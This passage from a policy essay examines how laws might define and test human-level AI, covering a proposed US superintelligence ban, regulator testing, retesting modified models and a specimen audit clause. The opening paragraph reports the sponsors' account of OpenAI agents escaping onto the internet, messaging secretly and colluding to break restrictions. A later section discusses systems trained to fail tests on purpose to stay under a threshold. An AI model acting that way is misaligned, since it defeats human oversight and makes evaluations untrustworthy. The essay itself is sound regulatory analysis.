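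The sponsors think existing systems are already out of control. Their first announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites a July incident in which, by their account, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet without permission, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or pause if their systems outran their safeguards, and none has taken meaningful steps to do so. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support the sponsors.

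On that view, the bill is partly meant to cover current systems. It would also pause advanced development until a new agency had written safety rules. In Sanders and Casar's summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligence, so a developer might be able to keep a system after fixing it. But if possessing a system with a listed characteristic is already illegal, as Schlangen reads the bill, the developer would need some protection while fixing the system.

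Schlangen mainly criticizes the list of characteristics, not the comparison with people. "The capacity to automate" research specifies no level, so a system that automates one tedious step might qualify. Adding a threshold, such as completing half of a sample of research tasks without help, would answer part of the objection. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would deal only with AI that builds better AI. That bill would need a measure of research ability but not a test of general human-level ability.

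### Who owns the test, and who gets to see it

Whichever trigger a legislature chooses, someone has to maintain the test for years. A developer could run it cheaply but has an interest in the result. Private testing firms are more independent, though they may rely on developers for access and income. A public body can have legal powers to inspect a system and can keep the test items secret. The UK's AI Security Institute is a public body that tests new models before and after release, according to Rough's *AI safety* (2026). But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers to access models and of independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in UK regulation.

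ControlAI's draft would grant those powers and strictly protect the test. Inspectors could demand access to a system, test it without the developer watching, and forbid the developer to keep the questions or detailed results. The government could publish only general conclusions. This would do a lot to prevent leaks, but a company facing a fine of 10 percent of its turnover could hardly defend itself against a test it had never seen.

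One compromise is to let an independent expert examine the items for the developer under a duty of secrecy. Another is to disclose the items once a case begins and then replace them. The work this takes depends on how many systems share a set. If a regulator tests 40 systems a year, each with a new set of 300 tasks, the human answers alone would take experts 84,000 hours at the rate used earlier, or full-time work for about 47 people. If all the systems tested in the same quarter share a set, five people would be enough. But the regulator could then disclose nothing until the quarter ended, so a developer with a bad result in January would have to wait until April to contest it.

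The rule should also set fixed dates for measuring the human baseline on a new sample of people. If the regulator can choose when to test, companies will suspect it of picking the date to get the verdict it wants.

### When a modified system needs a new test

Developers update their systems constantly, and customers modify them further. A regulator can't repeat a full evaluation for every change, so the law needs a rule for when an old result stops being valid.

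The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act use compute for a related purpose. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The rule is easy to apply, but it would miss important changes that take little compute, such as the add-on memory that reversed the verdict in the earlier invented profile. A study of modified models for the Joint Research Centre proposes looking at changes in behavior instead of compute.

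A behavioral check works best if the regulator gives both versions the same tasks. Suppose the original passes 150 of 300 tasks and the modified version passes 171. If each version took a different random set of tasks, the gap of 7 percentage points could easily be luck, since it is only 1.7 times its standard error. Suppose instead that both took the same set, and the modified version passed 30 tasks that the original failed and failed 9 that the original passed. If the modification made no real difference, those 39 changes should split about evenly. The difference between 30 and 9 is 21, or 3.4 times its standard error of √39, which is strong evidence of an improvement.

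However, reusing items makes leaks more likely. A regulator could keep a small secret set for these comparisons and never use it for verdicts. A leak would then, at worst, cause an unnecessary retest or delay a needed one.

### Incentives near the line

If the threshold is 180 tasks, a developer whose system passes 178 has good reason to stop improving it, or to appear to have stopped. The developer could train the system to fail certain kinds of task, or split it into two products that each cover half of the abilities and let customers connect them. A law that covers easily modified systems addresses some of this, if the evaluator tests the products together.

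Deliberate failure is harder to detect from scores alone, so the regulator can compare the official test results with the developer's internal tests, sales claims and customers' experience. If a company tells investors that its model does the work of a good lawyer, but the model fails simple legal tasks in the official test, the regulator should want an explanation. This is another reason to treat the score as evidence, because none of that other information would count if the score were the sole trigger.

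Laws can also discourage developers from finding out what their systems can do. Under ControlAI's draft, a court judging recklessness has to consider whether the developer failed to act on warnings or test results, and a developer who never runs tests can't be faulted for ignoring the results. The draft partly counters this by having the court also consider whether the risk was foreseeable, and by requiring a self-reporting scheme so that people who report accidental findings have less fear of prosecution. Requiring developers to test their systems would address the problem more directly.

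Adding duties in stages as scores rise would make any single threshold less important. For example, developers might have to report results when a model reaches human level on 50 percent of tasks, accept an outside audit at 60 percent and seek approval before release at 70 percent. Going from 59 to 61 percent would bring an audit instead of a ban, so fewer developers would find it worthwhile to understate a score by two points.

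### A specimen clause

The following clause is for a law that requires outside audits of human-level systems. Its figures are illustrations:

> (1) The Agency shall test each system on 300 tasks, drawn at random from its published list according to published weights.
>
> (2) A system passes a task if, on one attempt and within the time allowed to people, its work is at least as good as that of the median US adult aged 18 to 65. The Agency shall test a new random sample of adults every five years. The Agency shall disregard running costs.
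>
> (3) The Agency shall test the strongest version of the system that two engineers can build in four weeks with $100,000 of computing.
>
> (4) If the system passes 197 or more tasks, the Agency shall presume that it is human-level. The developer may rebut the presumption with other evidence of the system's performance on the listed tasks.
>
> (5) If the system passes 164 to 196 tasks, the Agency shall decide on all the evidence, after consulting an independent panel.
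>
> (6) A result expires after twelve months, or earlier if a modified version does significantly better on a secret set of comparison tasks.

The underlying threshold is 60 percent, or 180 tasks. For a system exactly at that threshold, about 95 percent of samples would give a result within 17 tasks of 180. The band in paragraph 5 is based on this range.

| Measurement choice | What the clause fixes | Effect of a different choice |
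|---|---|---|
| People | Median adult, with a new sample every five years | Comparing with skilled workers would cover fewer systems |
| Breadth | 60 percent of weighted tasks | Counting abilities would require proof that the tests measure the same abilities in machines |
| Attempts | One | Counting the best of four would cover more systems |
| Cost | Ignored | A human-cost limit would exclude expensive systems |
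| Modification | Two engineers, four weeks, $100,000 | Testing the system as sold would let developers leave out an ability for customers to add |
| Role of the score | Presumption above the band, one indicator within it | A sole trigger would be more predictable but would give chance errors full effect |
| Retesting | Yearly, or after a significant improvement | A compute rule would miss cheap add-ons |

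The clause doesn't cover a system that passes 120 tasks and can also break into networks at an expert level. A legislature worried about such systems would need a separate trigger for each dangerous skill, with its own tests.
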